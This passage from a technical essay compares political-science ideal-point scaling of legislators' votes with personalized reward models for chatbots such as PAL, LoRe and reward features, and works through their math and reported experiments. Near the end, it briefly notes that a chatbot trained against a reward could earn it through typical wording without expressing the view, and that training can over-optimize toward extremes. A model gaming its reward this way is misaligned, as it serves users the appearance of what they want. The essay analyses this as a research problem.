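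Jackman calls this prior "innocuous" because it is the same for everyone and only fixes an arbitrary scale. That seems right for members who vote both ways often enough for the data to outweigh the prior. For a member who always votes on the same side, the estimate depends on the number of votes cast and how quickly the prior's tails fall off, neither of which describes the member's views.

NOMINATE instead confines members to the range from −1 to 1. When Poole and Rosenthal first ran it on the Senate of 1979, it placed Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at 1. Their nearest neighbours were Paul Tsongas at −0.81 and Gordon Humphrey at 0.59. These gaps seemed too large to Poole and Rosenthal. Kennedy had cast 28 conservative votes out of 412, against 44 for Tsongas, and Helms had cast 25 liberal votes, against 45 for Humphrey.

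Poole and Rosenthal traced the problem to the votes they had left out. The first run excluded every vote in which the losing side had less than 10%, but those are the votes that separate a handful of senators at one end from all the rest. Without them, the program has little information for comparing an extreme senator with a nearly extreme one. When Poole and Rosenthal lowered the threshold to 0.5%, Tsongas moved to −0.94 and Humphrey to 0.89. Changing which votes were included had shifted Humphrey's estimated position by 15% of the whole scale.

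When W-NOMINATE includes lopsided votes, it estimates the bills' positions less sensibly and has to force more of them back inside the permitted range. As a compromise, it drops only votes in which the losing side has less than 2.5%. For the House of 1999–2000, this left 871 roll calls, 202 fewer than the Bayesian model used. With the extra votes, the Bayesian model could tell the most liberal Democrats apart and spread them over a wider stretch of the line. The correlation of 0.996 between the two sets of positions does not reveal this difference, because it reflects all 440 members and only a few of them are at that end.

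## Reward models that place users and responses in one space

In roll-call scaling, researchers can place a bill only after members have voted on it. *PAL* can place a response that nobody has judged yet, because it computes the position from the text. Users have no such text, and many of them make few comparisons, so PAL restricts each user's position to a weighted average of K shared reference points, called prototypes.

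The method has two variants. PAL-A is an ideal-point model that scores a response by its distance from the user. PAL-B uses an inner product instead and has no ideal point in the usual sense. The paper's main results come from PAL-B, so they support ideal-point models only indirectly.

### PAL-A: distance to a mixture of prototypes

PAL-A scores a response for user i in five steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response together into an embedding.
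2. A small neural network f maps this embedding to the learned position f(x), a list of d numbers.
3. The user's weights average the prototypes p_1, …, p_K, which are points in the embedding space. The result is a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K.
4. The same network maps this average to the user's ideal point, u_i = f(a_i).
5. The reward is −‖f(x) − u_i‖².

*PAL* leaves out the minus sign, so its "reward" is lower for better responses. A footnote in the 2024 preprint acknowledges that it is really a cost.

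In the Tiny version, training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the two-layer function f, the prototypes, and the user weights. In the Large version, training also adjusts the language model. With OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, training PAL-A adjusts 1.6 million parameters in the Tiny version and 352 million in the Large one.

On the earlier line, a terse response is at 0, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 2. If there are prototypes at 0 and 2 and f leaves positions unchanged, a user with weights 0.75 and 0.25 on those prototypes has an ideal point at 0.5. The log-odds that this user prefers the long response to the medium one are −2.25 + 0.25 = −2, or a probability of 12%.

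If the user picks the long response anyway, the penalty is log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. Training can reduce it by raising the user's weight on the prototype at 2, by moving a prototype to the right, or by changing f so that the long response lands nearer to the user. It does some of each, using a random batch of comparisons from many users at every step. Everyone's choices therefore shape f and the prototypes, but only the user's own choices act directly on the user's weights. (Different prototypes can sometimes give the same ideal points, so a successful fit need not have found the only possible set.)

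To make the weights positive and sum to one, the program stores K unrestricted numbers for each user, takes the exponential of each and divides by the total. Because no weight can be exactly zero, a user can get arbitrarily close to a prototype but never reach it.

Some of the experiments use the logistic penalty from the example. Others use a hinge loss, which penalizes a comparison unless the chosen response leads by at least a fixed margin. A model trained with a hinge loss still predicts which response a user will choose, but the difference between the squared distances is no longer the log-odds of the choice.

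### PAL-B: a direction that depends on the prompt

PAL-A gives a user the same ideal point for every prompt. Someone may want one-line answers to factual questions but long bedtime stories, and f then has to place a short answer and a long story near each other. PAL-B lets the user's vector change with the prompt instead. Each prototype is now a function g_k that turns a prompt into a vector of length one, and f turns the response into another vector of length one. The reward is:

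w_i1 ⟨f(x), g_1(prompt)⟩ + … + w_iK ⟨f(x), g_K(prompt)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. For vectors of length one, it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The user's reward is therefore a weighted average of K shared scores. The paper's printed equations again favour the lower score, but reversing the direction of every g_k corrects this without changing what the model can represent.

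If two prototypes point in opposite directions for some prompt, averaging them with equal weights gives the user a vector of zeros, and the model gives each response in any pair a 50% chance of being preferred. In PAL-A, the same weights could instead describe a user who firmly prefers something in between.

PAL-B's rewards also lie between −1 and 1, so two responses' rewards differ by at most 2. An ordinary logistic curve would turn that difference into a probability of at most about 88%. This doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which response has the higher reward, but anyone using the probabilities themselves would need a steeper curve.

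Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They report that PAL-A was competitive in most settings but may take more engineering effort to train well.

### Placing a new user

For a new user, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the user's K weights. The weights sum to one, so there are K − 1 free numbers to learn, or just one if there are two prototypes.

In the example with prototypes at 0 and 2, a new user with weight w on the second prototype has an ideal point of 2w, and their log-odds of preferring medium to terse are 4w − 1. If the user picks medium in seven of ten such comparisons, the observed log-odds are log(7/3), or 0.85. The best estimate of w is therefore 0.46, which puts the user at 0.92. For a user who has made no comparisons, the paper suggests using the average of the users seen in training.

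The fit is especially simple if f is linear. Expanding the squared distances gives:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = ‖f(b)‖² − ‖f(a)‖² + 2⟨f(a) − f(b), u_i⟩

The squared length of the user's ideal point cancels, as it did for legislators. The first two terms are known, and with a linear f the ideal point is a weighted average of the mapped prototypes, so the log-odds are a linear function of the weights. Fitting the weights is therefore logistic regression with a constraint. In PAL-B, the log-odds are linear in the weights whatever f is. In PAL-A with a neural network as f, the weights pass through f before they enter the formula, so finding the best weights can be harder.

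Fitting so few numbers requires less data, but it also limits which users the model can represent. The weighted averages of the prototypes form their convex hull, which is a line segment for two prototypes and a triangle for three. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 2 and a new user's ideal point is at 3. The closest the model can get is 2. If we offer this user a long response at 2 and a very long one at 3, the user will choose the very long one 73% of the time, but the model predicts 27%. More comparisons from this user won't help, because no choice of weights reaches 3.

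*PAL* acknowledges this limitation and proposes adding or updating prototypes as new users arrive, which it leaves to future work. In principle, d + 1 prototypes placed far enough apart would enclose any group of users in a d-dimensional space, but training does little to push prototypes beyond the users it has seen, and K is often much smaller than d. The main text experiment used only two prototypes in a 512-dimensional space, so all of PAL-A's possible ideal points lay on a single curve through that space (f bends what would otherwise be a straight segment).

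### How much data the theory requires

The paper's theorems concern PAL-A with a linear f. Write m for the number of comparisons per user. The first theorem bounds the excess error on new pairs from users in the training data, meaning how much worse the fitted model does than the best model of the same form. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is:

√((d² + Kd + KN) / (Nm))

If the number of users N is at least of order d², the last term dominates and the bound shrinks to √(K/m). The number of comparisons needed per user to reach a given accuracy is then proportional to K. Canal and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2022 for a model in which every user has an unrestricted ideal point, but in that model the number is proportional to d. If two prototypes can describe users in a space of several hundred dimensions, the prototype model needs far fewer comparisons per user.

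But the condition on N is hard to meet. With d at 768, d² is about 590,000 users, whereas the main text experiment trained on ten. The theorem also assumes that the two items in each comparison are independent random points spread evenly over a sphere, but two responses to the same prompt are usually much more alike than two such points. Finally, it assumes a loss between 0 and 1, and the logistic penalty can exceed 1. So the result gives a good reason to expect prototypes to reduce the number of comparisons needed, but we cannot use it to calculate that number for a real system.

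The second theorem covers new users, whose weights the model fits from m comparisons after training. Its bound is:

√((d² + dK²) / N) + √(K/m)

The first term accounts for the error from learning f and the prototypes from a limited number of people. It doesn't fall as each person makes more comparisons. The theorem also assumes that new users come from the same population as the training users. It compares the fitted model only with the best model with K prototypes, so it doesn't limit the error for users outside the convex hull.

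Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular form of reward. For a model chosen in advance, they bound the gap between its average loss on the training data and its true average loss:

gap ≤ (g + √(g² + 18gN(V_within/m + V_between))) / (3N)

Here V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same user, and V_between is how much the average loss varies between users. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and g is log(2/δ). If V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound for 10,000 comparisons from ten users is about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same values and one comparison from each of 10,000 users, it is about 0.006.

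The bound suggests that a thousand extra comparisons from the same few people are a poor substitute for more people. Taken literally, it also favours asking each person only once, which can't be right for a model that has to learn something about each user. The bound leaves out this need because it treats the model as fixed.

### Summaries with assigned tastes

The main experiment on text uses Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues used a version that keeps the ten most active workers but replaces their real choices with assigned preferences, so that most of them always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one. This version came from the developers of personalised DPO, the main baseline in the experiment. DPO trains a chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the personalised form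 adds a learned vector for each user.

Chen and colleagues used 31 other workers as new users, randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries, and relabelled their choices to match. PAL used two prototypes and fitted each new user's weights from ten comparisons. All PAL figures below use OPT-350M.

| | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, same for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
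| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A, frozen language model | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-A, trained language model | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-B, trained language model | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Without the second prototype, the trained versions of PAL-A and PAL-B fell to 61.3% and 60.0% on seen users. PAL's advantage over personalised DPO on seen users is much smaller, at 1.7 percentage points, but PAL uses about a twentieth as many parameters.

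The 37-point difference on new users is less informative. Personalised DPO gives every new user the same generic vector, so it made no use of the ten comparisons that PAL received. The result shows that adapting to a user beats not adapting, which we would expect when users want opposite things. The task is also about as easy as adaptation can be, because there are only two possible tastes and a single comparison between summaries of clearly different lengths reveals which one a user has.

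PAL-A did much worse than PAL-B on new users. In the paper's appendix, PAL-A with a trained language model improved only from 73.4% to 74.4% when it had 100 comparisons per new user instead of 10, so a shortage of comparisons doesn't explain the gap to the 90.0% it reached on seen users. The search for weights may get stuck because they have to pass through f, but the paper does not test this. The task may also suit PAL-B better, because these users always want longer responses or always want shorter ones, which a direction describes more naturally than a point.

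The choice of language model also mattered. With OPT-350M frozen, PAL-A was barely better than chance, but with DistilBERT frozen it reached 73.0%. When the language model was trained too, PAL-A scored 90.0% with OPT-350M and 91.8% with DistilBERT. Chen and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT's embeddings represent whole sentences better. The small network f can only rearrange what the embedding contains, so it cannot make up for missing information.

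The 2024 preprint of *PAL* instead tested PAL-A on the choices that workers had actually made. PAL-A's accuracy on seen users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Personalised DPO reached 61.7%. The experiment used a frozen embedding model, and a better embedding might have revealed more differences between people. But the project that collected the dataset gave workers a fixed rubric and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, so there may have been few differences to find. The conference version does not include this experiment.

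### Images with real and added tastes

Pick-a-Pic contains more than 500,000 comparisons in which people chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. PickScore, a reward model trained on its first version, had the best previous results. The second version's test set contains 18,391 comparisons without ties, but 10,587 of these also appear in the first version's training or validation data. Chen and colleagues therefore report results separately for the 7,804 that don't overlap.

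On these, PAL-B scored 70.5% and PickScore 68.0%. PAL-B still scored 70.0% when it was trained only on the first version's training data, as PickScore was. PAL-B trained 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen image model, while PickScore trained 986 million. PickScore did better on the first version's test set, scoring 71.9% compared with 71.1% for PAL-B and 69.3% for PAL-A.

All these PAL models had only one prototype (K = 1), so every user has a weight of 1 on it and a given response gets the same reward for everyone. The results are therefore evidence that a small network on a good embedding can match a much larger model, but they don't show whether people differ. Chen and colleagues chose one prototype because the annotation rules left little room for disagreement. Of the 12,487 training pairs that several people had judged, they disagreed on only 701, or 6%.

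They therefore added differences in preference themselves. To build a dataset called Pick-a-Filter, they split 234 active users into two equal groups and assigned one a preference for red tints and the other a preference for blue. In each pair they altered, they tinted either the image the user had chosen in the group's preferred colour or the rejected image in the other colour. When they altered every pair, PAL-B correctly predicted 95.2% of the choices of users it had seen in training, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model shared by all users.

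In this construction, tint perfectly predicts a user's choice once the user's group is known, because one group always prefers the blue image and the other always rejects it. A model shared by all users cannot exploit tint because the two groups' preferences mostly cancel out, so it has to rely mainly on what was visible in the original images. PAL-B's score means that it found the hidden groups and assigned most users to the right one. As with summary length, the groups have opposite tastes, which is a much simpler division than one would expect among real people.

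### More than two groups

*PAL* also includes simulations in which the true positions are known. In one, 100 users each belong to one of three groups, each located at a point in a plane, and always choose the item nearest to their group's point. PAL-A with a linear f predicted 72.2% of new choices with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. With two prototypes, one landed near a true group and the other landed roughly halfway between the remaining two, where there were no users, so it would be a mistake to interpret that second prototype as a type of user.

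In another test, Chen and colleagues gave simulated users one of up to six interests, such as art or mathematics, from a set of statements Anthropic had written to test language models. Each user agreed with every statement that fitted their interest and rejected the others. Accuracy approached 100% for both variants when the number of prototypes matched the number of interests and each user had answered enough questions. More prototypes also required more answers from new users, as the theory predicts. In related simulations in the 2024 preprint, using several prototypes could lower accuracy when there was too little data per user.

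These tests give PAL-A more support than the Reddit results do. But the simulated users in the plane follow PAL-A's assumptions exactly and make no errors, so their results mainly confirm that training can find a structure of the right form when one exists.

### Related models without a distance

Other models keep the shared parts and individual weights but drop the distance. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each response and a reward in each cell. If 1,000 users and 10,000 responses had unrelated rewards, the table would contain 10 million separate numbers. If every user's row is a weighted average of the same five rows, 55,000 numbers are enough to fill it in. There are far too many possible responses for an actual table, so LoRe computes the shared rewards from the text. In the simplest version, each shared reward is a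 weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in a frozen embedding.

Barreto and colleagues take a similar approach, but they allow the user's weights to be any numbers, including negative ones. They call the K shared functions reward features.

| | Reward of a response for user i | User's weights |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A | Minus the squared distance between f(x) and f(a_i) | Non-negative, sum to one |
| PAL-B | Weighted average of ⟨f(x), g_k(prompt)⟩ | Non-negative, sum to one |
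| LoRe | Weighted average of K functions of prompt and response | Non-negative, sum to one |
| Reward features | Weighted sum of K functions of prompt and response | Any numbers |

Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe. In PAL-B, each shared function must be an inner product of a vector computed from the response and a vector computed from the prompt, while LoRe allows any function of the prompt and response. Both LoRe and the reward-feature model place a new user as PAL does, by fitting only that user's weights.

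Whether weights can be negative affects which users a model can represent. Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, possible users. If the shared functions are the 13 properties themselves, unrestricted weights can describe all of these users. Non-negative weights cannot describe anyone who dislikes adverbs unless the model also has a shared function that rewards their absence. LoRe therefore has a version of the convex-hull problem too, although it can avoid it by learning more functions. Even unrestricted weights cannot represent a taste that depends on a property that no shared function captures.

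In these simulations, Barreto and colleagues trained a model with 32 reward features on comparisons from many simulated raters and then tested it on 500 new ones. With ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted about 70% of their other choices. An ordinary reward model with only its last layer refitted to the same ten comparisons did no better than one with no adjustment. When choices are pooled, the effects of properties that some people like and others dislike cancel out, so nothing in training makes the network keep information about those properties. Any method of this kind therefore needs training data that identify which user made each choice if it is to adapt to new users later.

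Two general-purpose chatbots, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were given the same ten comparisons in their prompts and predicted the next one no better than chance. I don't expect this result to hold for current systems, because both models are now old and tastes made of 13 independent likes and dislikes are probably harder to predict than most people's.

Barreto and colleagues also tested a setting closer to real disagreement, using existing reward models as the users. They trained on all but one of the models and tested on the one left out. Their method matched or beat both baselines in most cases. But they had first removed every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, so the result applies only where preferences clearly differ.

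LoRe's strongest results come from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models scored the responses to each prompt. Bose and colleagues simulated users by taking weighted averages of the ten scores. When most users closely followed one of the ten, LoRe reached 93.3% on new users, against 86.4% for a shared reward, but these users were built in exactly the way LoRe assumes. On PRISM, which contains judgments from real people from 75 countries, LoRe reached 71.0% on new users and the shared reward 61.0%, with an average of fewer than four comparisons per user to learn from.

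### PAL as a baseline

PAL did considerably worse in this paper by Bose and colleagues than in its own. On PersonalLLM, with the same diverse users, it scored 86.5% on new users, about the same as the shared reward. When the simulated users were more alike, it scored slightly lower than the shared reward, at 91.8% against 93.1%. On PRISM it nearly equalled LoRe on users seen in training, at 70.8%, but reached only 59.0% on new users, 2 points below the shared reward. It did better on the real choices in Reddit TL;DR, where it beat the shared reward on new users by 4.9 points with 100 training comparisons per seen user, but was 0.5 points behind with 150. PAL's accuracy also improved little as new users made more comparisons. Bose and colleagues had an interest in LoRe doing well, and they report a single figure for PAL although they describe both variants, so we cannot tell from these numbers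 whether the distance caused the weaker results. The numbers do suggest that PAL's 91.6% on new users in the summary-length experiment depended heavily on how simple those users' tastes were.

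## Distance rewards and inner-product rewards compared

PAL-B drops the distance, but it also lets a user's vector change with the prompt. The gap between its accuracy and PAL-A's therefore doesn't show what the distance itself contributes. Part of the answer follows from algebra. Multiplying out the square in the distance reward gives:

−‖f(x) − u_i‖² = 2⟨f(x), u_i⟩ − ‖f(x)‖² − ‖u_i‖²

The last term cancels, as before, when we compare two responses. This leaves twice an inner-product reward, minus the squared norm of the response's vector. The norm is the vector's length, but we use "length" here only for the length of answers.

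### One extra coordinate

The norm term doesn't depend on the user, so we can treat it as one more coordinate of the response, to which every user gives the same weight. The response becomes (f(x), ‖f(x)‖²), the user becomes (2u_i, −1), and their inner product equals the distance reward up to a constant.

For example, let x be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and take a user who likes 150 words best. If the response vector is (x, x²) and the user vector is (3, −1), their inner product gives a reward of 3x − x². The reward is 2 for 100 words, 2.25 for 150 and 2 for 200.

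The reverse also works, as long as the response vectors' norms have an upper limit. We can give each response an extra coordinate that brings its norm up to that limit, and give every user a zero there. The norm term is then the same for all responses, so a distance reward ranks them exactly as the inner product did. Either kind of reward can therefore produce the same rankings as the other with one more dimension, if the model is free to learn it. In a space of several hundred dimensions, with a neural network as f, the choice of reward hardly limits what the model can represent, though it may still affect what the model learns. The choice matters more when there are few dimensions or when f is linear.

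If f gives every response a norm of 1, the norm term drops out without any extra coordinate:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = 2⟨f(a) − f(b), u_i⟩

Both rewards then rank responses identically, and their log-odds differ only by a factor of two. PAL-B places its responses on such a sphere, so for any given prompt its reward is highest at the point on the sphere in the direction of the user's vector. If f maps answer lengths onto an arc, a user whose vector points at the middle of the arc prefers medium-length answers.

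The two rewards also converge when the ideal point is very far away. Put it at a distance t from the origin in the direction v, where v has norm 1. Dividing the reward by 2t doesn't change the ranking:

reward / 2t = ⟨f(x), v⟩ − ‖f(x)‖² / 2t + a constant

As t grows, the middle term vanishes and only the direction matters. For example, suppose 100 words correspond to 0.01 units on the map and a user's ideal point is at 50 units. The log-odds that this user prefers 300 words to 200 are almost exactly 1, as are the log-odds for 1,100 words over 1,000. The ideal point shows only that this user has preferred longer answers so far, even though its literal position corresponds to an answer of 500,000 words.

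### Wanting something in between

If length is the only dimension, an inner-product reward is a constant times the length. Depending on the constant's sign, the reward is always higher for longer text or always higher for shorter text, so it cannot represent a preference for about 150 words.

| Length of answer | Distance reward, ideal of 150 words | Inner product, longer is better | Inner product, shorter is better |
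|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 150 words | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 300 words | −2.25 | 3 | −3 |
| 1,000 words | −72.25 | 10 | −10 |

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Under an inner-product reward, a response exactly halfway between two others, a and b, gets the average of their rewards, so it can never beat both. Under a distance reward, the halfway response gets that average plus ‖f(a) − f(b)‖²/4. For answers of 100 and 300 words, the halfway answer of 200 words gets a bonus of 1.

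This bonus is the same for every user, including those who would rather have 100 words. A distance reward therefore assumes that a compromise is always better than the extremes are on average. Some people may want a one-line answer or a full essay but dislike anything in between, and no ideal point on the length scale describes them.

### Training a chatbot against each reward

The difference grows when a developer trains a chatbot to score highly. What follows is a derivation from simple assumptions, not an experimental result.

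Suppose the chatbot's answers have lengths that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. As in the idealized setting of Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward). One version of the reward is minus the squared distance from an ideal of 150 words, and the other subtracts 1 for every 100 words. Multiplying the normal curve by each exponential gives another normal curve, with these means in hundreds of words:

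distance reward: (3 + 3β) / (1 + 2β)

inner-product reward: 3 − β

| Strength of training (β) | Mean length, distance reward | Mean length, inner-product reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 180 | 100 |
| 5 | 164 | −200 |

An answer can't have −200 words, so the normal curve is a poor approximation in the last row. In practice the chatbot would give the shortest answers it could. The distance reward instead brings the mean closer and closer to 150 and narrows the spread, from 100 words to 30 when β is 5. When β is 1, the two rewards give the same mean, so a developer who trained lightly and looked only at the average length would not notice the difference.

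The two rewards also behave differently when a developer trains one chatbot on the average reward of several users. With distance rewards, the best response is at the mean of the users' ideal points, so users who want 100 and 300 words get 200. With inner-product rewards, equally strong and opposite preferences from two users cancel out, so training doesn't change the length.

A distance reward doesn't always prevent over-optimization. The reward depends only on f(x), so a text that f places at the ideal point gets the highest possible reward even if it is bad in some way that f doesn't capture. If the fitted ideal point lies beyond anything the chatbot can write, training pushes the responses to an extreme, much as it would with an inner-product reward.

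### A test on written opinions

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) examines which reward better describes people's choices, using 11 datasets from online deliberations with a total of 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Three are surveys in which people rated AI-written statements about abortion or the personalization of chatbots. The other eight come from Remesh and Polis, platforms where participants write statements and vote on each other's. The topics include campus protests, Brexit and a universal basic income.

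Each participant in this study wrote about their own views, and the embedding of that text, rather than votes, determines their ideal point. A test case, which the researchers call a triplet, consists of the participant's text, a statement they rated higher and a statement they rated lower. The model is correct if it gives the first statement the higher score.

Of the 1.46 million triplets, 93% come from a single Polis conversation. The results are therefore averaged over datasets, but this gives four datasets with only 11 to 19 participants each the same weight as the others.

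An ordinary embedding model can get these triplets right by matching vocabulary, since people who share a view often use the same words. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' texts, one that expressed the same opinion in different words and one that reversed the opinion but kept most of the wording. In one example, "legal" became "illegal" and religion went from having "no place" in politics to having "a place". The reversed text had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, compared with 0.82 for a paraphrase that kept the opinion.

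The researchers made 875 of these "hard" triplets. Four off-the-shelf embedding models scored 58% to 65% on the natural triplets, but only 6% to 48% on the hard ones. A score far below 50% means the model mostly followed the wording.

Blair and colleagues first tried retraining the embedding model on synthetic triplets of the same kind. They prove that a model can reduce its Bradley–Terry penalty by giving wording less weight if the wording tends to favour the wrong statement when opinions are held fixed. After training on 750 synthetic triplets, the best of the four models improved from 48.3% to 80.0% accuracy on the hard triplets, and from 65.2% to 68.6% on the natural ones. When they trained it on triplets in which wording and opinion agreed, it reached only 59.3% on the hard ones.

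For topics with recorded votes, they also left the embedding model unchanged and learned a linear map from its embeddings to 20 dimensions. They fitted a separate map for each dataset and tested it on participants whose votes they had not used for fitting. The original embeddings have a norm of 1, but the mapped ones don't, so distance and inner product can produce different rankings.

| Score of a statement | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
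|---|---|---|
| Distance, same linear map for both texts | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Inner product, same linear map for both texts | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Distance, separate linear maps for participant and statement | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Distance, neural network instead of a linear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |

On the natural triplets, distance and inner-product rewards differ by 0.3 points, which is no more than the variation between training runs. On the hard triplets, distance rewards lead by 7.8 points.

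Blair and colleagues suggest that the norm term may capture the quality of a statement, which an inner product would miss. Their breakdown of the scores makes this doubtful, because on the hard triplets the norm term favoured the wrong statement on average in 9 of the 11 datasets. Its mean across all 11 was −0.22, compared with 1.19 for the inner-product part of the same score. The two statements in each hard triplet are also rewrites of the same text by the same model, so it isn't clear why the correct one should be of higher quality.

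It seems more likely that training with a distance produces a better map. With a distance and a single map, no statement can score higher than the participant's own text. An inner product allows a statement to score higher by lying further in the same direction, and separate maps may place the participant's own text away from their ideal point. Preventing statements from outscoring the participant's own text may help the map keep what identifies an opinion and discard the wording. Scoring the hard triplets by inner product alone, using the map trained with distances, would test this directly.

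### What this implies for chatbot rewards

The study gives no reason to prefer distance rewards for choices that people made. Distance rewards have an advantage only on the hard triplets, which no participant judged. Their correct answers depend on the instructions to GPT-4o and on the assumption that people would agree with a paraphrase of their own view.

The setting also suits ideal points. People who vote on opinions have usually formed a view that they can write down, and most statements can be closer to or further from that view. Chatbot users rarely write the response they would like to receive, so PAL has to infer their positions from their choices. Of the 11 datasets, the survey on chatbot personalization is the closest to a reward model's task. The distance score got only 67.5% of the hard triplets right there, its lowest result on any dataset.

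The neural network's poor result suggests that PAL-A, which also uses a neural network as f, could perform poorly too. But Blair and colleagues fitted their network separately to each topic, often with few participants, and concluded that it overfitted. A reward model trained on many more comparisons might not overfit.

The results show that two rewards can be equally accurate on ordinary comparisons and still differ considerably on texts where wording and opinion conflict. Retraining the embedding model before fitting the distance map also helped mainly on the hard triplets, where accuracy rose from 81.1% to 87.4%, compared with 77.6% to 78.0% on the natural ones. This matters for reward models because training changes what a chatbot writes. If a reward partly depends on wording that usually accompanies a view, a chatbot can earn it by using the wording without expressing the view, and a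 test on ordinary comparisons would not reveal the problem.

### How quickly preferences fade with distance

So far, the distance has always been squared. Under this assumption, people are almost certain to choose the nearer of two options even when both are far from what they want, as in the earlier example with options at 10 and 11.

The alternative in NOMINATE is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function of the distance d:

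reward = h × exp(−c²d²/2)

Here h is the height of the curve and c is its sharpness. With h at 8 and c at 0.5, the curve near the ideal point is almost the same as minus the squared distance, apart from a constant. The table shows how often a user picks a response at 1 over a response at 0.

| Position of the user | Squared distance | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 72% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 91% |
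| 5 | 99.99% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 50% |

Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, illustrate the difference between squared-distance and Gaussian utility with a legislator who wants no new fighter jets. Squared distance implies that this legislator cares far more about the choice between 998 and 1,000 jets than between 58 and 60. Under a Gaussian curve, the legislator may hardly care about the choice between 998 and 1,000. The Gaussian seems more plausible for answer length, because someone who wants 150 words probably has no strong preference between 5,000 and 5,100.

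The earlier result that a distant ideal point acts as a direction also depends on squaring the distance. If the reward is instead a Gaussian curve of fixed width, a user whose ideal point is far enough from the options is indifferent between them.

### Estimating the shape from votes

Carroll and colleagues, who include Poole and Rosenthal, estimated the shape instead of assuming it. They used the fact that an exponential can be written as an endless sum:

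exp(−z) = 1 − z + z²/2 − z³/6 + …

With z equal to c²d²/2, the first two terms give squared distance and the remaining terms turn it into a Gaussian. The researchers multiplied the remaining terms by a number α between 0 and 1. At 0 the utility is quadratic, falling with the squared distance, and at 1 it is Gaussian. They then estimated α and the positions of the legislators and the outcomes together from the votes.

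On simulated votes by 100 legislators on 500 bills, the method gave 0.985 when the true utility was Gaussian and 0.054 when it was quadratic. It gave 0.038 for quadratic votes in two dimensions, so a missing second dimension did not make quadratic utility look Gaussian in this simulation.

For the US Senate of 2005–07, the estimate was 0.996, although Carroll and colleagues had started the program at 0 with positions fitted under quadratic utility. The House data strongly favoured the Gaussian in every Congress after 1829, but the Senate data did so consistently only from 1947. Earlier Senate estimates varied widely. For the Senate of 1797–99, which had 43 members and 194 votes, the estimate was 0.215 with a large margin of error. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, and their estimates were more precise for chambers with more members and votes. They also found values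 of at least 0.986 for the US Supreme Court, the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and the California legislature.

These results are good evidence that squared distance exaggerates how consistently people choose between distant options. They are weaker evidence for the Gaussian, since the method only compares these two shapes and mixtures of them. It also assumes a single dimension and normally distributed noise that doesn't depend on position. A quadratic model in which everyone occasionally votes at random would also avoid predicting near-certain choices at large distances, and might fit about as well. Carroll and colleagues accept that different assumptions about the noise could produce a different shape, and suggest reading the curve as a description of how positions translate into choices.

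As in the House of 1999–2000, the shape of the utility function made little difference to the estimated positions. In the Senate of 2005–07, positions from the quadratic model correlated at 0.950 with those from the mixed model, and positions from the Gaussian model correlated at 0.958. The mixed model was almost exactly Gaussian there, so most of its disagreement with the other two must come from something other than the shape.

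### People who care more about distance

Carroll and colleagues then kept the Gaussian curve but gave each legislator their own sharpness c. In the four Senates from 1999 to 2007, members near the ends of the scale generally had sharper curves than those in the middle, so they were more likely to vote for the nearer outcome. Supreme Court justices showed a similar pattern.

Senator Russ Feingold was an exception. In the Senate of 2005–07, the model placed him at −3.23, far to the left of the next most liberal senator, Tom Harkin, at −1.31. But Feingold's sharpness was only 0.40, compared with 0.92 for Harkin. Feingold sometimes voted with Republicans against the rest of his party, and low sharpness makes such votes less surprising. When he joined eight Republicans in opposing a bill that passed by 79 votes to 9, his lower sharpness made his vote 59 times more likely under the model, and his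 more extreme position made it about three times more likely. Sharpness also mattered far more over his whole record. Giving him Harkin's sharpness lowered the natural logarithm of the probability of his votes by 89, while giving him Harkin's position lowered it by about 9. His extreme position may partly reflect these unusual votes rather than more liberal views.

An inner-product reward can represent differences in how consistently users choose, because a user's vector has a norm as well as a direction. Doubling the norm doubles the log-odds of every choice without changing the user's rankings. In a distance reward with the same scale for everyone, a user's consistency depends on the location of their ideal point, so the model can represent an erratic user only by moving that point. In principle, *PAL* allows each user a different function for converting reward differences into choice probabilities,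 but its training procedure applies the same loss to everyone.

### Why the shape matters for rewards

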